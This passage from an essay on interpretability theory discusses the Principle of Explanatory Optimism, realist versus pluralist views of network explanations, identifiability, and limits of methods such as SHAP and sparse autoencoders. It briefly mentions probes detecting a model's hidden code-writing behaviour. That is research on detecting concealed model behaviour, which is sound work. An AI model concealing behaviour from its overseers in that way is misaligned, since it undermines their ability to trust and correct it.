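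A short description can still be hard for people to follow, just as compressing a file usually makes it harder to read. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore need a further assumption, which they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its strong form, people can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence that belongs to a certain "explanatory complexity class"; in its weak form, they can understand most of it. The principle would fail if important parts of a network's behaviour depended on alien concepts, which people could not grasp even with good explanations, unlimited time and suitable tools.

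Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer no arguments that the principle is true. They leave it to others to define the complexity class, decide how to measure "most", and prove or refute the result. Until someone does, nobody can use the principle to forecast anything. If a method fails on some network, a defender can always reply that the network is outside the class or that nobody has found the right explanation yet. Even a precise and proven version would only guarantee that an understandable explanation exists, not that a sparse autoencoder or a circuit search could find it.

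They nevertheless consider the weak form necessary for mechanistic interpretability to succeed, and think researchers should reconsider their direction if it proves false. This seems right if success means understanding the network, but less clearly so for practical goals. The probes that detected the hidden code-writing behaviour worked without anyone understanding how the model produced it.

### One true algorithm or many useful summaries

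Realists about explanation hold that a network carries out one particular algorithm, whether or not researchers discover it. Pluralists hold that a network can have several correct descriptions, each suited to a different purpose.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi take the realist side. They argue that a network has a unique "ur-explanation", an idealised account of how its internal structures produce its outputs. An explanation is then faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's activations at each layer, so matching the final output is not enough. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes the pluralist side but argues that its case does not depend on refuting realism. Even if there is one true algorithm, researchers need evidence that singles it out, so the problem of identifiability remains.

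The network with two copies of a bit gives realists some support. The circuits with only A or only B looked correct because the researchers had asked too few questions, and five questions were enough to leave one answer. But the network can still be truly described either as outputting its input or as copying its input twice and combining the copies. The second description is more detailed, but someone who only wants to predict the output doesn't need the detail. The tiny XOR network that Méloux and colleagues studied is a harder case for realists, because many interpretations remained consistent even though the researchers knew every weight.

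Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede much of this. They accept that the best explanation for a person depends on the concepts she already has, her goals and the precision she needs. They also hold that no general algorithm could find the best explanation for every model, dataset and purpose, which is a broader claim than the no free lunch theorem that Han and colleagues proved for attribution. The remaining disagreement is over whether all good summaries approximate a single underlying explanation. This disagreement matters little to someone choosing a method, because she mainly needs to know how wrong the summary is likely to be.

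Other researchers expect better methods to solve the problem without a general theory. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues, however, that many of the improvements so far, such as comparing probes with random baselines, are statistical remedies that researchers introduced one method at a time. Both sides are right about some cases. On the artificial data with equally common features, switching from BatchTopK to TopK was enough. But no improvement in computing SHAP scores can overcome the impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues. Better methods help when the evidence already determines the answer, but otherwise researchers need different evidence or stronger assumptions.

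A third objection is that people want explanations for too many purposes for one theory to cover. Barbiero and colleagues attribute to Murphy (2023) the view that interpretability will never have a universal mathematical definition. They reply by making the user part of the definition, in three of their four conditions. But they take as given the kinds of model a user can reason about, and nobody has a list of these for a doctor or a judge.

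*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes a similar proposal. Researchers choose the questions, the allowed explanations and the error measure to suit their purpose, and those choices objectively determine which explanation is best. They can still choose a task that favours the explanation they already prefer, but if they report the choice, readers can take it into account.

A theory can leave inputs to the user and still be useful. An engineer who supplies a signal's highest frequency gets the required sampling rate from the sampling theorem. A researcher who supplies μ, 𝓔 and D gets a definition of error, but not the number of questions or interventions needed to make the error small. To work towards such a number, the paper suggests that theorists determine, for each common class of explanations, which explanations a standard set of questions cannot distinguish, which extra questions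 would distinguish them, and how much data this would take. The paper works out only the case of the network with two components, and does not calculate how much data it would take.
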